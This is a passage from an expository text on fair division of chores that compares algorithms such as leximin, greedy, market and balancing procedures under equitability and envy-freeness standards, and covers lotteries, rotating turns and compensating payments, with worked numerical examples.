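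Leximin took about 140 seconds on average to solve a synthetic problem, and the greedy procedure took less than one second. Freeman and colleagues conclude that leximin is the best method known for dividing chores once. Spliddit's method suits chores that the same people divide repeatedly, because it equalises burdens on average but not in each draw.

The greedy procedure is easy to carry out and satisfies EQX, which is stricter than EQ1, but it produced a wasteful division in each of the 1,000 synthetic problems.

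The figures for leximin may somewhat overstate its performance. In the synthetic problems, each person had 1,000 points to spread over 20 chores, and the method of drawing the ratings put most of them between about 20 and 80. As a result, few people hated one task far more than another, as Ben hates p. Leximin has more trouble with EQ1 when a task that is light for one person is very heavy for another.

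The researchers also had to round the Spliddit data because the market algorithm needs whole numbers. They rounded each person's rating for each copy of a chore up to the next whole point. If someone's 100 points covered several hundred copies of chores, most of those copies would be rated 1. Chores with nearly identical ratings are easy to divide, so rounding may have made some of these problems easier than the ones people entered. For this reason, the researchers removed the most extreme cases, those with more than 1,000 copies of a chore.

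### The price of equitability

In *The efficiency of fair division*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues define the *price of equitability* for burdens, which measures how much equitability can raise total disutility in the worst case. For each problem, we divide the lowest total disutility of any equitable division by the lowest total of any division. The price is the largest value of this ratio over all problems in which each person's disutilities for all the tasks add up to the same total. For Ana and Ben's original two tasks, the ratio is 61.5/50, or 1.23.

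When n people share divisible tasks, the worst-case ratio of the total disutility in the best equal division to the smallest possible total is exactly n. In the best equal division, everyone bears t, the lowest level to which any division can reduce the largest individual burden, so the total is nt. In any other division, someone bears at least t, so the total is at least t. The ratio therefore can't exceed n.

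The ratio can approach 2 for two people. Suppose Ana rates two tasks at 100 and 0, and Ben rates them at 1 and 99. If Ben does the first task and Ana does the second, the total is 1. To equalise their burdens, Ana also has to do 1/101 of the first task, and each of them bears about 0.99. The total nearly doubles but rises by less than one point out of 100, so a high ratio doesn't always mean that anybody suffers much.

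In other cases the loss is serious. In *Dividing Connected Chores Fairly*, Heydrich and van Stee study burdens such as a garden or a road, where each person has to take one unbroken stretch. Their two-person example can be illustrated with a 10 km road that would give either person 100 points of disutility if she took all of it. One person minds only the 200 metres around the midpoint, and the other minds every part equally. If the first takes everything up to 4.9 km, she bears nothing and the other bears 51 points. To make their burdens equal, they have to cut the road at 5 km, where each bears 50. This adds 50 points to the first person's burden and takes only one point off the second's.

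Heydrich and van Stee prove that the price of equitability for connected stretches is also n. But they show that, as with cake, some equal division is always among the best for the worst-off person. When burdens are divisible, equality therefore never has to increase the largest burden, however much it increases everyone else's. In the example, the largest burden fell from 51 to 50.

This table compares equality with the other standards for three or more people.

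| Standard | Divisible burdens | One connected stretch each | Indivisible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | n | n | No limit |
| Proportionality | Between (n+1)²/4n and n | Between n/2 and n | n |
| Envy-freeness | At least (n+1)²/4n | No limit | No limit |

The last column covers only problems where some division meets the standard. When tasks are indivisible, the only equal division may give people the tasks they hate, so the ratio can be as large as we like. When people want connected stretches, the ratio has an upper limit for equality but not for envy-freeness, which is another reason to prefer equality in that case.

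Allowing a gap of one task doesn't remove the problem. *Equitability and Welfare Maximization for Allocating Indivisible Items* (Sun, Chen and Doan, 2023) shows that the price of both EQ1 and EQX is infinite for chores, whether we measure the total burden or the worst-off person's burden. For goods, either standard can be met without reducing how well the worst-off person can do. The price measured by total value is only 3/2 for EQX with two people, and at most about 1.21 for EQ1.

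A group learns very little from an infinite ratio, because the ratio can be infinite when the best possible total is close to zero. Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *A Fair Allocation is Approximately Optimal for Indivisible Chores, or Is It?*, measure the difference between the two totals instead. If everyone has 100 points, a fast method always finds an EQ1 division with a total disutility of at most 100 for the whole group. EQ1 therefore never has to raise the total by more than one person's points.

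EQX can result in n times as much disutility. Li and colleagues construct problems in which each person has one task that takes up nearly all her points and that the others hardly mind. They add a few smaller tasks of increasing size, chosen so that a division is EQX only if everyone does her own worst task. Everyone then bears nearly 100 points, although another division would bring the group's total close to zero. In the example with p, q and r, EQX raises the total from 7 to 197, out of a possible 204.

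Finding the division with the lowest total disutility that meets either standard is also hard. For EQX, Li and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee a total much better than the worst possible one. For EQ1 with three or more people, it is NP-hard to guarantee a total that exceeds the lowest EQ1 total by at most half of one person's points. But two people can get as close to the lowest EQ1 total as they like.

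These results apply when the number of tasks or the size of the ratings can grow without limit. For a fixed number of people with modest whole-number ratings, Sun and colleagues give programs that find the EQ1 or EQX division with the lowest total, or the one that is best for the worst-off person. For Carla, Dev and Eva, the EQ1 division that is best for the worst-off person has burdens of 5, 3 and 2, which improves on the market algorithm's 6, 2 and 2. But the division these programs find may still be wasteful, because they search only among divisions that meet the chosen standard. With p, q and r, the best EQX division still has burdens of 100 and 97.

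### Which algorithm to use

For a list that people will divide once, leximin is the best method to try first, since two or three minutes is a short wait for a rota that will last for months. As a shortcut, a group can take the linear program for divisible tasks, require every fraction to be zero or one, and have a solver minimize the largest burden. Among the divisions with that largest burden, the group should then find one with the lowest total, since otherwise people with smaller burdens may bear more than they need to. The result is always Pareto optimal, but it may not be DEQX. Guaranteeing DEQX requires the full leximin calculation.

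If the list of tasks is too long for leximin, the market algorithm is a reasonable substitute. The group can compare the algorithm's result with the division that gives each task to whoever minds it least. If the algorithm's result has a much higher total disutility and one person has taken on a task she hates, as the idle plumber did, it may be better to accept a division that isn't EQ1.

The greedy procedure is useful when people have no computer or want to follow every step, but its result is best treated as a starting point. They can look for exchanges that make both people better off, including exchanges of whole shares. An exchange may break EQX, as it does when Ana's and Ben's disutilities fall from 100 and 97 to 2 and 5, but it is still worth making because it leaves both better off.

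If people say only whether they mind each task, and not how much, a simpler method is enough. Each task goes to someone who doesn't mind it, if there is such a person, and people take turns taking the tasks that everyone minds. The resulting division is EQX, DEQX and Pareto optimal.

A small group that has already promised its members an EQ1 division, for example in a written agreement, can use Sun and colleagues' program to find the EQ1 division that is best for the worst-off person. It can then show members the leximin division next to it, so they can see who is worse off because of the promise and by how much.

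## Adding freedom from envy when tasks cannot be split

If everyone assigns the same total disutility to the tasks and the tasks are divisible, splitting every task evenly gives equal burdens and leaves nobody envious, though it is often wasteful. When tasks cannot be split, a group can at best hope for a division that is nearly equal and nearly envy-free, and with three or more people even that may not exist.

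A division is *envy-free up to one task* (EF1) if, for all agents i and k with A_i not empty,

c_i(A_i \ {j}) ≤ c_i(A_k) for some task j in A_i.

It is *envy-free up to any task* (EFX) if the inequality holds for every task j in A_i that agent i minds. EQ1 and EQX have the same left side, but their right side is c_k(A_k), agent k's own disutility for his share.

If everyone has the same ratings, c_i(A_k) equals c_k(A_k). EF1 is then the same as EQ1, and EFX the same as EQX, so the greedy procedure satisfies all four. The division it produces can't be wasteful either, because every division has the same total disutility. The two standards can therefore conflict only when people's ratings differ.

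### How different ratings create a conflict

For goods, one person with different tastes is enough. This example is adapted, with round numbers, from Hosseini and colleagues' 2026 paper on combining the two standards. Three people divide six goods. Two of them value the first good at 55 and the others at 1 each, while the third values every good at 10, so each person's total is 60.

At least one of the first two people does not get the first good and has a share worth at most 5. If the third person had two goods, she would still have 10 after losing one, which would break EQ1, so she has at most one good. The first two people then have at least five goods between them, so one of them has three or more. The third person values those goods at 30 or more, and at 20 or more with one removed, but she values her own share at no more than 10, which breaks EF1.

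The examples for chores involve more disagreement. Suppose four people have to divide a public talk and seven errands.

| | Talk | Each errand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Dev | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Eva | 73 | 1 | 80 |
| Finn | 73 | 1 | 80 |

At least one of Eva and Finn doesn't give the talk, and that person bears at most 7. If Carla or Dev did two tasks, they would still bear 10 without one of them, which is more than 7, so EQ1 limits each of them to one task. Eva and Finn must then do at least six tasks between them, so one of them does three or more and still bears at least 2 without the worst one. Carla and Dev can't both give the talk, so one of them does at most one errand, which Eva and Finn would rate at 1, and EF1 fails.

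Freeman and colleagues used these ratings in 2020 to show that EQ1, EF1 and Pareto optimality can't always be satisfied together. The argument doesn't use Pareto optimality, so EQ1 and EF1 can conflict even if a group accepts a wasteful division. For four people, the construction in the 2026 paper can produce the same ratings on a different scale.

The group has to give up one of the two standards. Here are two reasonable ways to do so, both Pareto optimal.

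| Division | Carla | Dev | Eva | Finn | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla does the talk and an errand, and the others do two errands each | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 | Not EQ1 |
| Carla does the talk, Dev does one errand, and Eva and Finn do three each | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | Not EF1 |

Nobody envies anyone in the first division, but Carla and Dev bear ten times as much as the other two. In the second, Eva would still bear 2 without one of her errands, and she rates Dev's share at 1, so the division fails EF1 by one point out of 80. I would choose the second division, which also lowers the group's total from 44 to 26.

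With three people, EF1 and EQ1 can conflict by an even smaller margin. In another example from Hosseini and colleagues, the first person rates eight tasks at 12.5 each. The second rates seven of them at slightly more than 2 each, say 2.05, and the third rates those seven at 1 each. Both hate the eighth task and give it the rest of their 100 points. To satisfy both EF1 and EQ1, the first person would have to do only the eighth task, and the others would have to divide the remaining seven into three and four. But the second person would then bear at least 4.1 even without one task, while the third would bear at most 4, so EQ1 would fail by at least a tenth of a point.

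### A balancing procedure for two people

Two people with the same total can always have both EF1 and EQ1. Hosseini and colleagues prove this with a procedure almost as simple as the greedy one.

1. Find the person with the smaller burden so far. If there is a tie, choose either.
2. Subtract her rating of each remaining task from the other person's rating, and give her the task with the largest result.
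3. Repeat until no tasks remain.

The greedy procedure uses only the ratings of the person whose turn it is. This one also accounts for how much the other person would mind the task. Suppose Ana and Ben have these ratings.

| | Gutters | Ironing | Lawn | Shopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Ben | 11 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 30 |
| Ben's rating minus Ana's | −3 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

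On her turn, Ana takes the remaining task with the highest number in the last row, and Ben takes the one with the lowest.

| Who takes a task | Task | Ana's disutility | Ben's disutility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lawn | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | Gutters | 5 | 11 |
| Ana | Shopping | 8 | 11 |
| Ana | Ironing | 16 | 11 |

Ana would rather have Ben's share, which she rates at 14. Without the ironing, her disutility would be 8. This is less than Ben's disutility of 11, so the division is EQ1, and less than the 14 she assigns to his share, so it is also EF1.

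The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step. Neither person minds her own tasks so far more than the other would mind them:

c_Ana(A_Ana) ≤ c_Ben(A_Ana) and c_Ben(A_Ben) ≤ c_Ana(A_Ben).

Suppose the first inequality failed at some point. Ana would then have a task g that she minds more than Ben does. Because their totals are equal, there would also be a task h outside her share that she minds less than Ben does. Ana would have preferred h to g, so Ben must have taken h before she took g. But g was still available then, and Ben would have preferred it to h, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for the second inequality.

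As with the greedy procedure, removing the last task the worse-off person took gives EQ1. By the invariant, she minds the other person's share at least as much as he does, so removing the same task also gives EF1.

The procedure also does well on tasks p, q and r, for which the greedy procedure gave Ana a disutility of 100 and Ben 97. Ana takes p, Ben takes r and then q, and their disutilities are 2 and 5.

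But it doesn't always find the best division. In the table above, Ana could do the lawn and the ironing while Ben does the gutters and the shopping. Ana's disutility would be 13 and Ben's 15, and neither would envy the other. A short program would find this division by checking all sixteen possibilities.

The result can also be wasteful, because the procedure compares the differences between ratings instead of their ratios. Suppose Ana rates two large tasks at 10 each and four small ones at 0, while Ben rates the large ones at 16 each and the small ones at 5 each. Ana rates a seventh task at 32, and Ben rates it at 0. The procedure gives Ana both large tasks and Ben the rest, so each bears 20. If Ana swapped one large task for the four small ones, she would bear 10 and Ben 16. Looking for such exchanges before anyone agrees to the rota can prevent this waste.

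### What goes wrong with different totals or stricter standards

The guarantee for two people no longer holds if their totals differ. Suppose there are four identical tasks, which Ana rates at 10 each and Ben at 1 each. Only giving each person two tasks is EF1. Ana then bears 20 and Ben bears 2, and removing one of Ana's tasks still leaves her with 10, which is more than Ben bears.

For goods, Hosseini and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether two people with different totals have a division that is both EF1 and EQ1. They start from the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a good that both people value at that number. Three extra goods are worth a great deal to Ana and nothing to Ben. EQ1 lets Ana have at most one of these, and EF1 then requires her to have at least one, so she gets one and Ben gets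 two. Ana's ordinary goods can then be worth no more than Ben's under EQ1 and no less under EF1, so the numbers must split evenly.

Even when two people have equal totals, there may be no division that is both EQX and EFX, as the tasks p, q and r show. The only EQX division gives Ana q and r. Without one of them she would still bear 50, while she rates Ben's task at 2, so the division isn't even EF1. The 2026 paper gives a different counterexample, which works only if EQX and EFX also cover the removal of tasks that a person doesn't mind. When two people with equal totals divide goods instead, there is always a division that is both EQX and EFX.

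### Tasks that people either mind or don't mind

Prospects are much better when everyone who minds a task finds it equally unpleasant. For example, colleagues might rate each task by the hours it takes, except that anyone who enjoys a task can rate it at zero. Hosseini and colleagues show that EF1 and EQ1 are then compatible for any number of people, even if their total ratings differ.

Tasks first go to people who don't mind them, as with ratings of 0 and 1. Everyone has the same ratings for the remaining tasks, so any division of them that is EQ1 is also EF1. Adding the first group of tasks to people's shares doesn't increase their burdens and can only make those shares look worse to others.

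If the group uses the greedy procedure for the remaining tasks, the result is EQX and EFX as defined above. It is also Pareto optimal, because no one minds a task less than the person who gets it. Freeman and colleagues had already noted this for ratings of 0 and 1.

For ratings of 0 and 1, the 2026 paper also proves that EFX and EQX are compatible even when they cover the removal of tasks that the person doesn't mind. The method first divides the tasks that everyone minds as evenly as possible. It then adds other tasks to the lighter shares, keeping track of who doesn't mind them. If enough tasks are left over, it adds one to each of the lighter shares to match the heavier ones. Otherwise, it finalizes the heavier shares and repeats this with the remaining people.

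I doubt that this stricter guarantee is worth having in practice. Suppose Ana and Ben both mind the first of three tasks, only Ben minds the second, and only Ana minds the third. The obvious division gives Ana the second task and Ben the other two, so Ana bears 0 and Ben bears 1. This fails the stricter test because removing the third task from Ben's share leaves his burden at 1, still above Ana's. The method instead gives Ana the second and third tasks and Ben the first, so each bears 1. Ana is worse off than under the obvious division, and Ben is no better off, since he didn't mind the third task.

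### Why goods are harder

If each person values every good at 0 or 1, and everyone's values add up to the same total, then up to seven people can always divide the goods in a way that is both EF1 and EQ1. The method gives everyone either t or t + 1 goods that they want, for the largest t possible. Giving a leftover good to someone who wants it might make that person too well off for EQ1, so the method gives it to someone who doesn't. That person gains nothing, but others may envy the larger share. A leftover chore doesn't create this envy, because giving it to someone who doesn't mind it makes that person's share less attractive to everyone else.

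With seven people or fewer, someone can always take the next spare good without causing too much envy. The proof does not work for eight people, and with 113 people the result does not always hold. Hosseini and colleagues give a counterexample with 341 goods, of which each person wants exactly 165.

In the example, 83 people want the same 165 goods. Giving each of them two would take 166, so someone gets at most one. EQ1 then limits everyone to two wanted goods. The other 30 people have different tastes, chosen so that for any four goods, at least one of the 113 people wants all four. If anyone had four or more goods, someone who wants four of them would still see at least three wanted goods in that share after one was removed, but would have at most two. EF1 therefore limits every share to three goods, so the 113 people can take at most 339.

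Nobody yet knows whether the two standards can conflict in this way for groups of 8 to 112. The conflict doesn't arise if goods can be thrown away, because each person can then be given exactly t goods they want and nothing else. Chores can't be thrown away, but when they are rated only 0 or 1, both standards can be met without discarding any.

### What each standard can promise on its own

For whole tasks with additive disutilities, near-equality has been easier to guarantee than near-envy-freeness. The greedy procedure always gives an EQX division. When Freeman and colleagues described the procedure in 2020, nobody knew whether an EFX division of tasks always existed. In June 2026, He and Tao showed that it doesn't, using a counterexample with four people and thirteen tasks.

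| | Three large tasks | Five tasks of type B | Five tasks of type C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla and Dev | 20 each | 1 each | 7 each | 100 |
| Eva and Finn | 20 each | 7 each | 1 each | 100 |

Under EFX, nobody can do two large tasks, so three people do one each. Suppose Carla does none. Each of the others must consider her share at least as bad as 20. Otherwise, at least one of them could do only their large task and the other two could do at most one more task each, leaving Carla with far too much.

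Everyone can rate Carla's share that badly only if it contains at least three tasks of each type. Her disutility is then at least 24, or 23 without her smallest task. Only two tasks of type C are left for the other three people, so one of them does no type C tasks and at most two of type B. Carla rates that person's share at 22 or less, so EFX fails. Starting with someone else leads to the same result, because each person has a partner with the same ratings.

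For the same tasks, the greedy procedure can produce an EQX allocation with burdens of 34, 34, 28 and 28. It doesn't have to find a share that several people all consider bad enough.

He and Tao also show that for four or more people, there may be no division that is both EFX and Pareto optimal, even if everyone rates every task at either 1 or the same larger number. An EFX division always exists for four people with such ratings.

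*Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) proved that the weaker standard, EF1, is always compatible with Pareto optimality when disutilities are additive. Earlier proofs covered only special cases, such as three people or two types of chores. The corresponding result for EQ1 dates from 2020.

Like the market algorithm for EQ1, Mahara's proof uses prices and weighted totals to rule out waste. The price of a task is its lowest weighted rating. A person whose tasks have a total price no higher than anyone else's can't envy anyone, because other people's tasks never give her less disutility per unit of price than her own.

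A relative of Sperner's lemma shows that for some set of weights, each person is in this position in at least one of the divisions that tie for the smallest weighted total, though the division may differ from person to person. The proof therefore changes the ratings very slightly to remove coincidences, then searches step by step for a tied division that is EF1 for everybody. The changes are too small to affect the result for the original ratings. For a fixed number of people, the computation takes polynomial time. The result also extends to people who are supposed to do different shares of the work.

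### Which pair to aim for

If the list is short enough, a computer can check every division for EF1 and EQ1, and then choose, from those that satisfy both, the one that is best for the worst-off person. For longer lists, the choice depends on the number of people and the kind of ratings.

| People and ratings | Aim for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, with identical ratings | EQX and EFX | Greedy procedure |
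| Any number, with one agreed rating for each task that some people may replace with zero | EQX and EFX, with Pareto optimality | Give tasks to people who don't mind them, and use the greedy procedure for the rest |
| Two people with the same total | EQ1 and EF1 | Balancing procedure, then a search for exchanges that help both |
| Three or more people with the same total | EQ1 and Pareto optimality | Market algorithm, then a check for EF1 |
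| People with different totals on a scale they trust | EQ1 and Pareto optimality | Market algorithm |
| People with no agreed scale | EF1 and Pareto optimality | Mahara's method |

The EF1 check in the fourth row will often succeed. In simulations by Freeman and colleagues, the market algorithm's divisions also satisfied EF1, although nothing guarantees this. Leximin satisfied EFX in more than 80% of the problems in each dataset. But the synthetic problems contained few ratings as lopsided as those in the counterexamples with the talk and the eight tasks.

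When the check fails, the group should look at who still feels envy after dropping one of their own tasks, and how many points of envy remain. If the remaining envy is as small as Eva's, accepting it is probably better than doubling Carla's and Dev's burdens. If it is large, the group can compare the division with one that is EF1 and Pareto optimal, and let members decide which complaint they find more serious.

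## Evening out the remainder with lotteries, turns and money

When tasks can't be split, some inequality usually remains. In the original two-task example, Ana rates task one at 10 and task two at 90, while Ben rates them at 60 and 40.

| Ana does | Ana bears | Ben bears | EQ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task one | 10 | 40 | yes |
| Task two | 90 | 60 | yes |
| Both tasks | 100 | 0 | no |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | no |

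If each does the task they mind less, Ben still bears 30 points more than Ana. They can deal with this gap by drawing lots, taking turns or having Ana pay Ben.

### Equal expected burdens

Suppose a lottery selects division A^k with probability p_k. The lottery is equitable *ex ante*, or in expectation, if

Σ_k p_k·c_i(A_i^k) is the same for every agent i.

A lottery has a property *ex post* if every division it can select has that property.

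With additive disutilities, a 3/13 chance of doing task two adds as much to Ana's expected disutility as doing 3/13 of the task. The linear program for divisible tasks therefore also gives the probabilities for a lottery. Ana always does task one and does task two with probability 3/13, so she and Ben both have an expected disutility of 30.8.

Spliddit's lottery for chores worked this way. According to Freeman and colleagues, a second linear program turned the fractions into a list of whole-task divisions with probabilities, and the site then drew one division from the list. For Ana and Ben, the list has two divisions. With probability 10/13, Ana bears 10 and Ben bears 40. With probability 3/13, Ana does everything and bears 100, while Ben bears nothing.

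Almost one draw in four therefore gives Ana all the work. The lottery did worse than leximin in simulations because of such draws. Equal expectations alone are a weak requirement, since if everyone has the same total disutility for the work, a group can meet it by giving all the work to one person chosen at random.

### Ruling out bad draws

A group can instead list the divisions it would accept, such as those that are EQ1, and look for probabilities that equalise the expected burdens. The linear program is to minimise μ, subject to

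- Σ_k p_k·c_i(A_i^k) = μ for every person i
- Σ_k p_k = 1
- p_k ≥ 0 for every division k on the list.

*Best of Both Worlds Guarantees for Equitable Allocations* (Bhaskar, HV and colleagues) uses these conditions to study when such a lottery exists. It covers goods, but EQ1 for chores is the same inequality with disutilities in place of values, so its EQ1 results also apply to burdens.

Ana and Ben have only two EQ1 divisions. If p is the probability that each does the task they mind less, then

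10p + 90(1 − p) = 40p + 60(1 − p), so p = 1/2.

They can toss a coin, but each then expects a burden of 50.

| Lottery | Possible burdens for Ana and Ben | Each expects |
|---|---|---|
| Spliddit's method | 10 and 40 (probability 10/13), or 100 and 0 (3/13) | 30.8 |
| EQ1 divisions only | 10 and 40 (1/2), or 90 and 60 (1/2) | 50 |
| All the work to one person | 100 and 0 (1/2), or 0 and 100 (1/2) | 50 |

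The coin toss limits the gap to 30 points, but raises each person's expected burden by about 19. Half the time, they each get the task they hate and would both gain by swapping. If they always swap then, Ana ends up with 10 and Ben with 40 either way, so the toss makes no difference. Spliddit's method avoids this problem. *Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency* (Sun and Chen, 2024) proves that a lottery that is Pareto optimal in expectation selects only Pareto optimal divisions.

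Bhaskar and colleagues prove that a lottery can always give two people with the same total equal expected burdens, with an EQ1 division in every draw. Two EQ1 divisions are enough, one in which Ana bears at least as much as Ben and one in which Ben bears at least as much as Ana. Choosing between these divisions with the right probabilities gives Ana and Ben equal expected burdens.

The proof starts with an EQX division. Suppose Ben bears δ more disutility than Ana, and Ana minds one of his tasks at least as much as he does. If they swap their entire shares, Ana bears δ more than Ben, because all the tasks together add up to the same disutility for each of them. EQX implies that Ben rates the task at δ or more, so Ana does too, and removing it from her new share brings her disutility down to Ben's or lower. If Ben has no such task, the proof moves tasks between them one at a time until the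 division is suitable.

The guarantee doesn't extend to EQX. For the tasks p, q and r, the only EQX division gives Ana a disutility of 100 and Ben 97, so no lottery over EQX divisions can equalise their expected disutilities.

A coin toss can also limit envy. Hosseini and colleagues show that two people with the same total disutility can always sort the tasks into two piles so that the division is EF1 whichever pile each person gets. If a coin decides who gets which pile, neither person prefers the other's prospects, and each expects half of her total disutility, which is no better than splitting every task in half.

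### Why three people may have no such lottery

With three people, equal expectations can be incompatible with EQ1 in every draw. This example multiplies ratings from Bhaskar and colleagues by five.

| | Large task | Each of three small tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 7 | 11 | 40 |
| Dev | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| Eva | 25 | 5 | 40 |

If Carla did two or more tasks, she would still bear at least 7 after one was removed. At most two tasks would remain for Dev and Eva, so one of them would bear 5 or less. EQ1 therefore limits Carla to one task.

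| Carla does | Carla bears | Average for Dev and Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Large task | 7 | 7.5 |
| One small task | 11 | 17.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 20 |

Carla bears less than the average of the other two in every EQ1 division, so the same is true of her expected burden in any lottery over those divisions.

The failure is small here. Carla can do the large task every time, while Dev and Eva toss a coin to decide who does two small tasks and who does one. Carla's expected disutility is then 7, and Dev and Eva's is 7.5 each. Most groups would probably accept a difference of half a point out of 40.

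Deciding whether an exact solution exists is strongly NP-hard in general, and NP-hard even for three people. For a fixed number of people with small whole-number ratings, a program can list every combination of burdens that an EQ1 division can produce and check whether some mixture of these combinations gives everyone the same burden.

Bhaskar and colleagues also offer a weaker guarantee that is always available, even when totals differ. For any two people, removing one task from the worse-off person's share and adding one to the better-off person's share would close the gap. The method first divides the tasks equally, as if they were divisible. It then uses a result by Aziz and others to build a lottery in which each person's actual burden is always within one task of her expected burden. This guarantee is reassuring when there are many small tasks, but it still allows Ana to bear 100 and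 Ben nothing.

### A lottery that discourages lying

Sun and Chen designed a three-step lottery called RandChore for cases where each task has a publicly known disutility that is the same for everyone who minds it.

1. If anyone reports not minding a task, choose one of those people at random to do it.
2. Put everyone in a random order.
3. Deal out the remaining tasks in that order, from lightest to heaviest, going round as many times as necessary.

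Suppose we change Ana and Ben's ratings so that task two is a burden of 60 for each of them, while task one is a burden of 40 for Ben and 0 for Ana. Ana does task one, and the random order determines who does task two, so each expects a burden of 30.

If Ana pretends to mind task one, she has an even chance of getting either task. Task one gives her no disutility, so her expected disutility is still 30. If Ben pretends not to mind task two, he always gets it, and his expected disutility is 60. In general, pretending to mind a task doesn't reduce a person's expected disutility, and pretending not to mind one can only increase their chance of having to do it. A group can't reduce its combined expected disutility by lying together either.

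Each draw is EQ1, EF1 and Pareto optimal, and it has the lowest possible total disutility. The largest burden is at most twice the lowest that any division could achieve. Expected burdens are equal, and nobody would prefer another person's prospects.

The protection against lying applies only before the draw. If Ana comes first in the order and reports honestly, she gets task two and a burden of 60. If she had pretended to mind task one, she would have received that task and borne no burden. The organiser should therefore draw the order only after collecting everyone's reports.

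Sun and Chen also show that no method without randomness can always select an EQ1 and Pareto optimal division while ensuring that nobody gains by lying. Suppose Ana and Ben each report a burden of 1 for each of four tasks. EQ1 requires giving them two tasks each, say a and b to Ana and c and d to Ben. Now suppose Ana doesn't actually mind a or b. If she reports this honestly, Pareto optimality requires giving her both, and EQ1 requires giving her one of the other two, so she bears a burden of 1. If she had claimed to mind all four, she would have borne no burden. Under RandChore, her expected burden is 1 in either case.

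The guarantees don't extend to tasks with two possible disutilities above zero, as the conflict over the talk and the seven errands shows.

### Taking turns

If the same tasks come up every week, Ana and Ben can turn the probabilities from Spliddit's method into a schedule. Over thirteen weeks, Ana does task one every week and task two in three weeks, while Ben does task two in the other ten. Each bears 400 points in total, an average of about 30.8 a week.

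A schedule works better than drawing lots every week, because with independent draws the total gap tends to grow, even though the average gap per week tends to shrink. After thirteen draws, the total gap has a standard deviation of about 197 points, and each person's expected total is 400. After a year, the standard deviation is about 395 and the expected total is 1,600.

Ana and Ben can keep the gap small along the way by recording their running totals and choosing the division each week that brings the totals closest together. Under this rule, Ana does both tasks in weeks 3, 7 and 11. The gap never exceeds 60 points and disappears in week 13.

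A simpler rotation requires no detailed ratings. In an earlier version of their paper, Bhaskar, HV and colleagues (2025) consider a lottery for n people and n tasks in which everyone moves along the task list by the same random number of places. If the group instead uses these divisions in turn, everyone does every task once in n rounds. Nobody has reason to envy anyone over the whole cycle, and the burdens are equal if everyone's total for the full list is the same. But Ana and Ben would each bear an average of 50 a week, because they would spend half their time on the task they hate.

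Hosseini and colleagues use a less wasteful rotation in their simplified version of RandChore. Any task that someone doesn't mind stays with that person, and people rotate only the tasks that everyone minds.

Turns stop being equal if the arrangement ends early. If Ben moves out after week 11, Ana has borne 60 points more than him. Ben also has a reason to leave just before a run of heavy weeks. Choosing a random starting point in the thirteen-week cycle helps, because Ana then has a 3/13 chance of doing both tasks in any given week. If something unexpected ends the arrangement, the random start favours neither person in advance, but one may still owe the other.

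Changes in the tasks cause a similar problem. Ana's three turns at task two might fall in the weeks when it is hardest. Running totals can account for this if people update their ratings without rescaling each week's tasks to 100 points, which would make a week with almost no work count as much as a very busy one. If someone new joins, the group has to recalculate the schedule and decide whether old totals still count.

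Even if the tasks stay the same, a person's total disutility over time may not equal the sum of the weekly amounts. For Ana, one week at 100 followed by three at 10 could be worse than four weeks at 32.5, although both total 130. Repetition also can't even out a task that comes up only once, such as organising a wedding.

### Paying the difference

Wang and Wei (2025), in *Achieving Equitability with Subsidy*, study payments from an outside source, which might be an employer or a parent. If person i receives p_i ≥ 0, a division of burdens is equitable with payments when

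c_i(A_i) − p_i is the same for every person i.

For a given division, the cheapest payments are

p_i = c_i(A_i) − min_k c_k(A_k).

Each person receives the difference between their own burden and the lightest one, so the person with the lightest burden gets nothing. Any smaller payment would leave the recipient worse off than that person. If Ana bears 10 and Ben bears 40, Ben gets 30 and both end up at 10.

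If nobody rates any task above 1, a group of n people can always find a division that needs at most n − 1 in payments. Any EQ1 division will do, including one from the greedy procedure, because the gap between two people is never larger than one task. The bound can't be improved, because if n people all rate n − 1 tasks at 1, somebody gets no task and the payments must total n − 1. For Ana and Ben, the largest rating is 90, so the bound is 90, well above the actual payment of 30.

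If someone else has already chosen the division, the payments can total as much as m for m tasks, because one person may be doing everything. For m goods and n people, they can total as much as (n − 1)m, because one person may have all the goods and everyone else needs compensation.

Finding the smallest possible payment is NP-hard, because the payment is zero exactly when an equal division exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. But the smallest payment is often the wrong goal. In the example used for levelling down, two people could bear 15 and 20, or 40 each. Bearing 40 each requires no payment, but paying 5 to the person who bears 20 would leave both at 15.

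If no outside money is available, the group can make payments among its members. Wang and Wei mention work by Aziz in which payments can be negative and add up to zero. If Ana pays Ben an amount t, then

10 + t = 40 − t, so t = 15.

Both end up at 25, which is better than the 30.8 they get from the lottery or the thirteen-week schedule.

### Equality and envy-freeness together

Payments can also remove envy, but only for some divisions. Equality requires c_i(A_i) − p_i = c_j(A_j) − p_j. To prevent person i from envying person j, we also need c_i(A_i) − p_i ≤ c_i(A_j) − p_j. Combining these conditions gives

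c_j(A_j) ≤ c_i(A_j) for all i and j.

In other words, each person must mind their own share no more than anyone else would. Wang and Wei prove that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. A group can always satisfy it by giving each task to whoever minds it least.

Ana and Ben satisfy it when each does the task they mind less. If Ben receives 30, Ana's disutility is 10, and it would be 60 if she had his task and payment instead. If they swapped tasks, paying Ana 30 would bring both to a disutility of 60, but she would envy Ben because she rates his new task at only 10.

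Without money, the four people sharing the talk and the seven errands couldn't even combine EQ1 with EF1. Suppose Carla gives the talk, Eva does four errands, Finn does three and Dev does nothing, so their burdens are 10, 4, 3 and 0. Paying each person the amount of their burden, 17 in total, brings everyone to zero, and nobody envies anyone.

Meeting both standards can cost more than equality alone. Suppose one person rates each of ten tasks at 0.99 and everyone else rates them at 1. She has to do all ten and receives 9.9. If no task is rated above 1, the payments never exceed m, but they can come very close, as they do here.

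### What the money is worth

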